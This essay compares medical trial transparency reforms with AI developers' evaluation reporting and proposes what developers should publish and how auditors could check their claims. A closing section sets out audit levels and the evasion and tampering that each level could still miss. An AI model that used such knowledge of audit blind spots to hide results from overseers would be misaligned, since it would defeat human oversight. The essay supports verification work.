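Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, but only their editors can enforce it. Researchers seem to have adopted some parts of it. In the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, the share of articles with a patient flow diagram rose from 17% before 2000 to 56% afterwards. A harder test of CONSORT is whether researchers also report the items that could embarrass them.

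Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading journals followed the items on outcomes. They took every trial that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015, 67 in all, and compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or, failing that, the registry. If researchers had changed an outcome and said so, the team counted it as correct, because there are often good reasons for a change. (The team added two outcomes to its own study at the end, and said so.)

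The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the trial authors had not identified as new, an average of more than five per trial. For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
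|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters it received, while the *BMJ*, which had the worst record on a tiny sample, published online both letters it received. Ranking these journals by the criticism they published would therefore have given a badly wrong order. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter.

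The editors' replies help explain why the checklist had so little effect. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although the articles included hundreds of unplanned ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that readers could compare an article with the trial's plan, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. In one dispute, the journal's editors insisted that an article reported the level of virus in patients' blood four weeks after treatment ended. The article actually gave the level in the fourth week of the 12-week treatment.

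The *Annals* editors had a better argument, which was that original plans can be poor and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also found nothing in the disputed articles that would change a trial's interpretation. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge whether the discrepancies they found would do so, and many concern secondary outcomes that few doctors would miss. But CONSORT allows researchers to depart from a poor plan as long as they say so, and the researchers had declared only 14% of the new outcomes. Switching is not always harmless, either. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that included eight studies of how switching affected statistical significance, and it had favoured significant results in half the trials.

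COMPare shows that a journal's endorsement of the CONSORT checklist is very weak evidence that its articles comply with it. It can't show whether CONSORT improved reporting, because it has no comparison with journals that don't use the checklist or with the years before the checklist existed.

### The duty to post results

A journal can't make anyone submit a paper, so registration and CONSORT do little about trials that nobody writes up. In 2007 the US Congress passed a law that requires sponsors of most drug and medical device trials beyond the earliest phase to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's completion. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified the requirement and extended it to trials of products that the FDA has not approved.

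The FDA can publicly name those who fail to comply and fine them, and the government can withhold their research grants. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary, puts the basic fine at up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. The law allows further fines for each day that a violation continues after a warning. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more than $5 billion in fines had gone uncollected. This total is theoretical and based on the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by Oxford researchers because the FDA did not publish its own count.

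In April 2026 the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law and were past their deadline had no results on the site. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose the period it had examined or the mix of drugs and devices. The figure also doesn't show how many of the other 70% had posted late. Even so, it means that sponsors now publish something about most of the trials they could once have kept quiet about, although they had ignored a legal duty for nearly a third.

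The FDA had given companies and researchers little reason to worry about penalties. It had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). In March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials and asked them to comply voluntarily. It had earlier rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). The latest formal notices went to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

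The European Union has a similar law and similar problems with compliance. Sponsors must post a scientific summary and a plain-language one within a year of the end of a trial in adults, or within six months for a trial in children, according to a letter from health groups to the European Medicines Agency (Formindep, 2026). Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the first study of compliance, which found that fewer than half of the trials covered had fully complied on time. Some sponsors had uploaded nothing. Others had uploaded summaries that lacked figures for the primary outcome or had the data blacked out, which would have passed as compliant if the regulator had only counted uploaded files.

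Reminders alone may improve reporting. Regulators in six European countries began contacting sponsors about missing results under the older rules, and the campaign group TranspariMED called their efforts "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. TranspariMED had campaigned for such reminders, so it is not a neutral judge. Four other national regulators seemed to be doing little or nothing. Fines remain unlikely in Europe too. Regulators expect them to be slow and legally complicated, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*.

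### Clinical study reports and Study 329

A summary of results includes only what the sponsor chose to report. The full account is the clinical study report, which a company writes for regulators and which can run to thousands of pages. The European Medicines Agency began publishing these reports for newly assessed drugs in 2016, once companies had removed personal and commercially confidential details from them. It suspended most of this work at the end of 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023. Companies can't easily avoid the policy, because the reports are part of their application to sell the drug. But there is little direct evidence on whether publishing the reports has made journal articles more accurate.

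Study 329 is the best argument for access to such documents. In this trial, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 adolescents. The 2001 journal article presented the drug as effective and safe. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the final study report, with limited input from the article's named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who prescribed the drug to adolescents. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud.

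In 2015 an independent group published a new analysis. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the group had obtained the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants (about 93 people). The group found that the first analysis had miscategorised some events, for instance by recording suicidal behaviour as "mood lability", and concluded that the trial had shown paroxetine to be neither effective nor safe for these patients.

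No check of the 2001 article alone could have revealed this, because a table that lists several cases of "mood lability" can still add up. The case report forms showed what the label covered. The practice was not unique to Study 329. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* lists other labels that obscured suicidal events in antidepressant trials, including "treatment failures" and "drop-outs".

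The reanalysis of Study 329 also involved judgement, and another group might have classified some of the events differently. The researchers picked the study because it was already notorious, so this one case can't show how often checking the original documents would overturn a published conclusion.

### Asking for the spreadsheet

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, tried to find out how often patient-level data would expose a problem in a trial. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials that the journal received over about three years. Carlisle had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them, and only the paper and public documents for the other 373.

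| | With patient-level data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Fatally flawed ("zombie") trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Tests such as GRIM work on a paper's averages, but a typical spreadsheet in the study had more than 4,500 cells to check. Carlisle coloured them by value, re-sorted the rows, and looked for repeated sequences and for final digits that appeared too often. He also recalculated the averages in the paper. In one spreadsheet, he found blocks of copied patient records only after sorting by age, height and weight. In another case, he asked about repeated sequences of numbers, and the authors said that a medical student had made up the data.

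The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of having the data, because at first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. In March 2019 the journal began to request them routinely from authors in the seven countries that sent it the most manuscripts. Carlisle's counts for those countries allow a fairer comparison. After the change, the share of their trials for which he had spreadsheets rose from 7% to 86%, and the share in which he found false data rose from about 7% to about 40%.

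The fairer comparison still leaves a roughly sixfold increase, and fraud seems unlikely to have grown that much within a year or so. But Carlisle could have become stricter or better at spotting problems. He made the judgements alone, knew where each trial came from, and acknowledges that his suspicions may have reinforced themselves. His definition of false data also includes wrong calculations, some of them honest mistakes. And one journal's checks can't keep all such trials out of print. About a third of the trials with false data were later published, nearly all of them in other journals.

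Carlisle had earlier become known for a test that uses only the averages printed in a paper. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups should differ in traits such as age and weight by about as much as chance would produce. Groups that are far too similar or too different suggest that something went wrong. The test has exposed prolific fraudsters, but in Carlisle's own study the averages looked unremarkable in 84% of the trials with false data, so the test would have missed them.

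The method also flags many trials for reasons that are hard to interpret. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied it to 568 published trials from all areas of medicine. Chance alone should have put 10% of them in the extreme range, but 26.2% were there. The figure fell to 20.6% after they allowed for authors who had confused the standard deviation with the standard error, and to 9.2% if they assumed that all the characteristics in a trial were strongly correlated, as height and weight are. That assumption is too strong for most trials, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, a study of back surgery and other spinal treatments, found no sign of widespread cheating in how researchers assigned patients.

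False data can affect treatment. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a project that screened the 374 trials behind 18 reviews of care in pregnancy and childbirth and excluded 95 as untrustworthy. The exclusions changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or their implications in six.

Simply asking for the data may also help. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* requested patient-level data for every trial it sent to reviewers. Of 68 groups of authors, 59 (87%) supplied it. Six groups (9%) replied that they had found errors in their own papers, before anyone at the journal had looked at the data. There was no comparison group, so some might have found the errors anyway, but the request took the journal only one or two emails. The timing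 probably mattered as well, because authors waiting for a journal's decision have a strong reason to cooperate.

### Which changes did the work

The evidence is strongest for access to raw data. Carlisle's results hold up under a fairer comparison, and the method works because someone who invents data has to get thousands of values right instead of a few averages. It is still uncertain how far his figures apply outside anaesthesia and to other reviewers.

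The case for a dated public plan is good but less direct. The heart trials show how many successes researchers could have claimed without one, and the antidepressant trials show better reporting after registration became normal, though neither study can isolate the cause. A plan also works only if someone spends the hours comparing it with the article and can insist on a correction. The five journals in COMPare had the plans, or could have found them, and still printed hundreds of undeclared changes.

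Of these reforms, only compulsory reporting of results deals with trials nobody wants to publish. Nobody has tested the requirement against a fair comparison group, but when a negative trial has a public entry and a legal deadline, people can at least see that its results are missing. This is how the FDA, the Oxford researchers and the European campaigners could count missing results.

Enforcement is harder to assess because regulators have rarely used it. The best contrast is with studies that the FDA requires, or agrees on with the company, when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (July 2026) reports that companies had completed these for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. Companies have more to lose in these cases because the FDA also controls their licence to sell the drug. But the comparison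 is only suggestive, since these are different studies, run by well-funded companies with approved products. The original antidepressant files are similarly suggestive. They were complete because the FDA had the plans in advance and companies needed its approval.

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is weak. They may help with routine items, such as diagrams of how patients moved through the trial, but a journal can endorse the CONSORT checklist for years while its editors misunderstand what it requires. Tests based on the averages printed in a paper are useful for deciding which trials to investigate, but passing them is little evidence that a trial is sound.

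Turner and colleagues favour a more radical change, the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the article before the study begins. Switching outcomes then doesn't help researchers get published, and editors can't reject the paper because the drug failed. More than 300 journals in various fields offered Registered Reports by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

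## What would a developer have to publish for its numbers to be checkable?

Medical journals and regulators have succeeded most clearly when they asked researchers for raw data or a dated plan. AI developers seldom publish either. *Evaluation Cards*, an audit from June 2026, measured what is missing from the public record for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The findings look terrible, but some depend more on how the auditors collected data than on what developers disclosed.

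### The settings that records leave out

The auditors counted each combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule once, which gave 50,461 results. They checked whether each result's database record included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens the model could write. Records for agents also needed the harness, a plan and the limits on the run. A result failed if any required setting was missing, and 48,698 (96.5%) failed. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 93% lacked both.

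Passing this check doesn't mean much, because a record with both settings can still lack the exact prompt, the snapshot and, for ordinary question-and-answer tests, the harness. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the audit, warns that "reproducible in principle" doesn't mean that anyone has reproduced the result.

Failing the audit doesn't show that anyone kept the settings secret. The audit takes its results from a shared database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), and most of the database's records come from papers and leaderboards. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard supplied 27,444 results, from six tests on each of 4,574 models. If the audit includes all of them, they make up more than half of its model-benchmark pairs. The leaderboard tested every model with the same public software, so outsiders could repeat the tests, but its exported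 data contain few settings.

The auditors also compared developers with outside testers on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. But developers do sometimes publish token limits. Anthropic gave them in the text of long PDFs for its biology tests and for Sonnet 5's web searches. Some developers' scores reach the database through LLM Stats, a website that collects them. Batzner and colleagues list what their converter keeps from that site, such as scores, prices and links, and neither setting is on the list, so the zero may come partly from the converter. The comparison is better evidence that developers' settings don't reach people who use shared databases than that developers never publish them.

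The auditors also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation it should have, or three of the 28 fields they looked for. This finding is weaker still, because it mainly reflects how few benchmarks had been described by a separate piece of software. Many of the fields come from descriptions that this software writes automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%.

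### How often two testers disagree

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are small variants that nobody else had much reason to test, so that share is probably lower for well-known models. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of academic knowledge, 41.4% of the models had results from at least two organisations.

Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same scoring rule, the auditors compared the highest and lowest scores. They flagged 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) because the two scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points for a percentage. The paper also gives a rate of 7.2% for all of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, and wrongly calls the two figures equivalent. Most of those pairs probably had no two scores that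 used the same scoring rule, so the 51.9% describes only the few that did.

The five-point rule doesn't account for chance. On AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, two more correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points. The rule also depends on matching names correctly. In one of the audit's examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while another tester, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, so the two testers may well have used different sizes.

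The EvalEval Coalition has since changed its rules. Its *How the four signals are computed* says a record now needs up to eight items, including the harness version, the test set and, for agents, the number of attempts. The record no longer needs a temperature for tests that score the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, an undated page from the coalition, reports that 78% of 134,652 results are incomplete and that parties disagree in 21% of groups. The rules and the data both changed, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% is not evidence that developers disclose more.

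The paper has some reporting problems too. The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the body gives 12 and 101,955. A table lists 12 people, so the abstract is probably out of date. The auditors tested their name-matching software on 200 names of each type and reported accuracies of 98.3%, 77.4% and 86.7%. Accuracy on 200 names must be a multiple of 0.5%, so they must have dropped or weighted some names without saying so. In an appendix, they start with 555 benchmarks and have 635 after removing duplicates. These errors don't change the main findings much, but they show how easily mistakes get into a paper, even one by people who care about reporting.

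### Five proposed standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. *EvalCards* proposes a short summary card for each model. Every Eval Ever is the data format used by the audit's database. PREP-Eval is a protocol for registering a test plan in advance. AI 800-2 is draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

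| Standard | What it asks for | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A detailed account of each chemical or biological test, from the threat it concerns to the result that would change the conclusion | Researchers graded three developers' reports against it |
| EvalCards | Languages, benchmarks, scoring rules, prompting methods, safety tests and outside risk assessments | Its own authors filled in cards for three models |
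| Every Eval Ever | A machine-readable record of each run, with an optional file of item-level results | About 230,000 results, most of them collected from papers |
| PREP-Eval | A plan before the test and a report afterwards | Under review and not yet in operation when the audit came out |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice for automated benchmark tests | Public draft, January 2026 |

Leading developers show little sign of following any of these in full. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what the developers were already reporting rather than whether they complied with it. McCaslin had also led the work on STREAM. To limit bias, two people graded most of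 the tests separately, and the team asked the companies for comments.

On each developer's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

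Some of the omissions could have misled readers. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later asked both models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader who didn't know it was the easier one could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

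*EvalCards* is easier to comply with but less useful for checking. Its example card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists each benchmark's scoring rule, prompting method and score, but omits the number of questions and the uncertainty. Without the number of questions, a reader can't test whether a percentage is possible. The framework does call for a form to challenge claims, which most system cards lack, with a named team and a published deadline for its reply.

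The Every Eval Ever format can hold nearly everything a checker needs, but it requires very little of it. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept partial records because a strict format would have excluded most existing results, so a record can pass their validation software and still be uncheckable. Their list of source organisations includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and shows only 108 results from Google DeepMind. A developer that submits results from its own account gets a verified mark, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*. The mark is evidence of who submitted the results but not of their accuracy.

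### A minimum release for one result

Nine items would let an outsider check most of what can go wrong with the earlier hypothetical score of 80% on 250 software-repair tasks. The company should already have all nine, because nobody can run and score the test properly without them.

| Item to publish | Error it would expose | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | Scores from different versions under one name | METR tested an earlier Mythos Preview than the one in Anthropic's index |
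| Harness and its version | Software that holds the model back | The official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning |
| Prompts and answer format | An easier or harder test under the same name | The virology test on which o3 and o1 tied |
| Budget of tokens and time | A limit that differs from the one described | The "1M token limit" in the Opus 4.8 card |
| Number of tasks and trials, and the averaging rule | Impossible percentages and wrong error bars | OpenAI's hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra, with no question count |
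| Item-level outcomes | Crashes, refusals and miscounts hidden in an average | Fable 5's losses in debugging after a filter changed |
| Table behind each chart | Reversed labels and wrong bars | OpenAI's GPT-5 launch charts |
| Scoring code | Grading that differs from the description | Anthropic's BenchCAD correction |
| Dated log with old and new values | Unexplained changes to a score | Anthropic's correction to Impossible Tasks |

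The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. According to Batzner and colleagues, testers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU because they used different harnesses.

Scoring code matters even for a measure that sounds standard. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The same predictions from Llama-2-7B on one collection of Wikipedia articles score 5.47 if the program averages the error over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words.

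Item-level outcomes are the most useful of the nine. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project at Stanford, and compared the individual answers with HELM's official ones. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's official score was zero. The item-level file showed that every official answer was blank, which suggests a fault in the software that ran the model. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers, and a few were right. On another test, the official run and the rerun used different questions because a software update had changed the order of the rows in the data. Someone who saw only the averages might have blamed either difference on the model or on chance.

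Item-level outcomes also make comparisons between models much sharper. Suppose that the new model passes 200 of the 250 tasks and its predecessor passed 190. Going by the averages alone, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 3.7, which could easily be chance. But the file might show that the new model passed 14 tasks the old one had failed, and failed 4 that the old one had passed. Only those 18 tasks affect the difference, so its standard error is

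√(18 − 10²/250)/250 = √17.6/250 ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points. The improvement is now more than twice its standard error.

The file would be small. With four attempts at each task, it would have 1,000 rows, each with a task code, the attempt number, the outcome, the tokens used and the reason the run stopped. The reason would distinguish a wrong answer from a crash, a refusal or an exhausted budget, so readers could apply their own rule for counting crashes.

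Batzner and colleagues have a better procedure for logging changes than most developers. Nobody may edit a record once the database has accepted it. A correction is a new record, and the old one stays online with a link to its replacement. Withdrawn records also stay online, with the reason for their withdrawal. Anthropic's changelog entry for Impossible Tasks, by contrast, left out both the old and the new figures. The database's procedure was untested when Batzner and colleagues described it, because no one had yet disputed a result.

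Some problems would remain even if a developer published all nine items. If the model had seen the questions in training, the resulting successes would look like any others. A developer could also invent the outcomes, although Carlisle's work on trial spreadsheets suggests that thousands of rows are harder to fake convincingly than one average. A complete release for one test also would not show whether the developer ran a second test and left it out.

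### What the AECI would need

For Anthropic's capability index, the equivalent of item-level outcomes is the table of scores used to calculate it, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the table covers 300 models and 300 benchmarks and a fifth of the cells are filled, as in Ho and colleagues' public data, it has about 18,000 numbers and would fit in a spreadsheet.

Anthropic would also need to publish the program that fits the index, the exact names of the models that fix its scale, and the score and date of every plotted point. Together with the table, these would settle most of the open questions about the index. The exact name of the reference model would have made the mix-up between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet obvious. The plotted dates would help explain why the steeper slope doesn't seem to fit the chart. With a list of the benchmarks behind each version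 of the index, readers could work out how much of a model's change in score came from the switch from 25 evaluations to 11.

Outsiders could also repeat the tests that Anthropic ran privately, such as removing whole families of benchmarks or refitting the index as of earlier dates. They could replace the error bars, which are probably too narrow, with ones based on a full resampling of the benchmarks.

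The developer could list the private benchmarks under codes such as B117. Readers could identify some of them by matching their scores with tables elsewhere in the card, but those scores are already public. Each column would also need at least a broad label, such as "programming" or "biology", so that readers could check whether the index favours programming. Any errors in the scores would still affect the index, and readers could find them only from the item-level results of each benchmark.

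### Registering a test before the model exists

Nothing on the list of nine stops a developer from choosing its tests, thresholds or analysis after seeing the results. Suppose that a model's true score is exactly at a danger threshold, so that it has an even chance of scoring below the threshold on any run. If the developer tries four reasonable set-ups and their results are independent, the chance that at least one falls below is

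1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

Results on the same tasks are never fully independent, which lowers the chance that at least one is reassuring. Even so, a developer that could choose which result to report after seeing them all would usually have a reassuring one.

Preregistration is meant to prevent this in medicine, and PREP-Eval proposes it for AI. Two similar criteria in STREAM are that a developer should state what evidence would overturn its conclusion and whether it decided this in advance, and that it should predict how future models will perform. In the June audit, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

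Drug trials have a fixed treatment, but an AI developer planning a test may not yet have the model. The plan can instead contain a rule, such as "the snapshot we release, plus the highest-scoring of three earlier snapshots that we name before testing". The developer has to fix the rule before it knows the scores. This is difficult because developers test snapshots throughout training, so by the time they choose a final version, they have a good idea of how it will do.

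An AI developer can experiment freely, then register a plan and run the test afresh. Medical researchers lack this advantage because they can't enrol the same patients again as if nothing had happened. The developer can still design the plan around what it has learned, but if it has to report the registered run, it can't report only the best of many runs.

Tests also change far more often than drug trials do. Anthropic, for example, should be able to drop its faulty computational biology tasks even if a registered plan included them. Medical researchers may change a plan if they declare the change, and the same rule would work here. A developer could keep one plan for all its models, dating and explaining each amendment. It could still report a test invented the week before release, but would have to label it as unregistered.

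A developer needs to plan its analysis in advance as well as its tests. Anthropic used three breakpoints for the AECI, and the resulting slope ratios fell on both sides of its threshold of two. If it had registered a rule for choosing one breakpoint, readers would have had a single answer and could have used the other two results to judge how much that answer depended on the choice.

The weakest objection is that schedules are short. Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, which left little time for paperwork, but most tests carry over from one card to the next, so a standing plan would need only a few amendments for each model. STREAM also calls for developers to report how much time they had to interpret their results before deployment, which would show whether a tight schedule had affected the safety decision.

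A developer that doesn't want competitors to read its plan for an unannounced model could deposit a hash of the plan with an outside registry and publish the plan on release day. Readers could then use the hash to confirm that the plan hadn't changed. To stop the developer from depositing several plans and revealing only the most convenient, the registry would have to publish the number of deposits and require the developer to reveal every plan eventually.

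Goldacre's team took hours to compare a medical trial with its plan, but an AI model could probably do most of the same comparison for a system card in minutes. The plan would also list what the card should report, which AI checkers need to know to notice omissions.

### What developers have good reason to withhold

The strongest reason to keep test material secret is that some of it is dangerous. The questions in a bioweapons test, and especially a model's correct answers, could help someone build a weapon. A list of which tasks the model passed and failed is much less dangerous, but it could still show which steps the model can help with, so the task codes should have no descriptions, or only very broad ones.

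Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a partly redacted example question, as OpenAI has done for one of its tests. An example would have helped readers of Anthropic's "bioweapons knowledge" test for Opus 4. The test's 33 questions were private, so readers couldn't tell whether they called for isolated facts or for planning, which have very different implications for risk. Where even a redacted description is too dangerous to publish, STREAM accepts confirmation from an outside party that has seen the details.

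Leaked questions are a different problem, because they are harmful only while the test is in use. Publishing one example from a 33-question test exposes 3% of its items, and the developer can avoid this by publishing a retired question instead. Item-level outcomes are safe to publish if they contain only "right" or "wrong". If they also include the model's choices on a multiple-choice test, each choice marked "right" reveals the answer to that question.

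Coded labels let readers follow a task from one model to the next without seeing the task itself. The Every Eval Ever format can label each task with a code calculated from the question and its reference answer. Someone could still identify an easily guessed question by computing the codes for thousands of likely questions and looking for a match. The developer could prevent this by adding a long secret string to each question before calculating its code, but would have to use the same string every time so that the codes still matched across models.

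Delaying publication also works well against leaks. Once a developer retires a test, it can publish the questions, answers and grading so that outsiders can find out how good the test was. Anthropic could do this for any of its dropped computational biology tasks that pose no danger. Delay doesn't help with hazardous material, because it stays hazardous. Delayed results also come too late to check a decision to release a model. At Anthropic's pace in the spring of 2026, item-level results published six months after a launch would describe a model that had already been replaced. Developers should therefore publish the outcomes and settings with the card and delay only the questions.

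Developers can fairly withhold some prompts and internal software as trade secrets. A developer that does so can run the test twice, once with its private harness and once with a public one, much as ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Outsiders could then reproduce the second score and see how much the private harness adds. Competitors would probably gain little from knowing the number of questions in a test or the size of an error bar. A snapshot's identifier can be an arbitrary code, so it need not reveal anything about the model.

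Publishing the nine items would cost little beyond the staff time needed to remove hazardous or confidential material. Converters already exist for three common testing programs, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Rerunning tests because nobody published the outcomes is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the results in their database would cost up to about $368,000. They assume about 1,000 short questions per test and leave out agents, which use far more tokens. ARC Prize spent almost as much on 12 runs of a single model.

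## Who can verify results whose data must stay private?

Anthropic concluded that people, not AI, had produced Mythos Preview's unusual gains. This was one of its most important conclusions about the model, and it was based on interviews that readers can't check. Anthropic admitted that the interviews were the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the research were sensitive.

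Anthropic wrote that it had told outside reviewers more, and referred readers to a later section of the card. That section names METR and Epoch AI as testers and describes an experiment in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project; Opus 4.6 had found two. It doesn't mention what the reviewers learned about the human research or whether they agreed with Anthropic's account of it.

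The same card shows how hard it is to decide who deserves credit, even inside the company. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims. Staff could also have underrated AI's help, so an auditor would want to look for both overestimates and underestimates.

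### What an auditor would do with a number

A test score is easier to audit than a claim about credit. An auditor with access to a company's records could start by tracing the score to its source. To check the 181 working exploits in the Firefox test, the auditor would find the logs of all 250 trials and count the successes.

The auditor would then check the grading by replaying some of the exploits. If the grading program had mistaken ten ordinary crashes for exploits and the auditor replayed 40 of the 181 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would be

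1 − (141 × 140 × … × 132)/(181 × 180 × … × 172) ≈ 92%.

If only one of the 181 exploits were a mistake, a sample of 40 would have a 22% chance of including it, but one mistake would hardly change the score. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a developer could pick 40 exploits it knew to be sound.

An auditor could rerun some trials to check whether the developer had described the test correctly. This would probably have exposed the false "1M token limit" in the Opus 4.8 card. The auditor could also check that customers get the same snapshot that was tested by comparing hashes of the two model files.

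Unreported test runs are the hardest to find. The auditor could compare the company's computing records with its list of tests and ask about any use that doesn't match a listed test. But a single test uses a tiny share of a large developer's computing power, and staff could record it under another name.

To check the claim about human research, the auditor would need different evidence, such as dated experiment logs, early drafts of the ideas and records of what the researchers had asked AI models to do. The auditor would also need to talk to the researchers without their managers present.

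### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) according to how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
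| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

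Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if people began investing heavily soon.

An AAL-1 audit would do little to verify the numbers in a system card, because the auditors run their own tests but mostly accept the company's account of its tests. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and can detect cherry-picked results. A developer determined to hide a bad result might still succeed, because a single test run is a small job, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to find small hidden jobs only at AAL-4.

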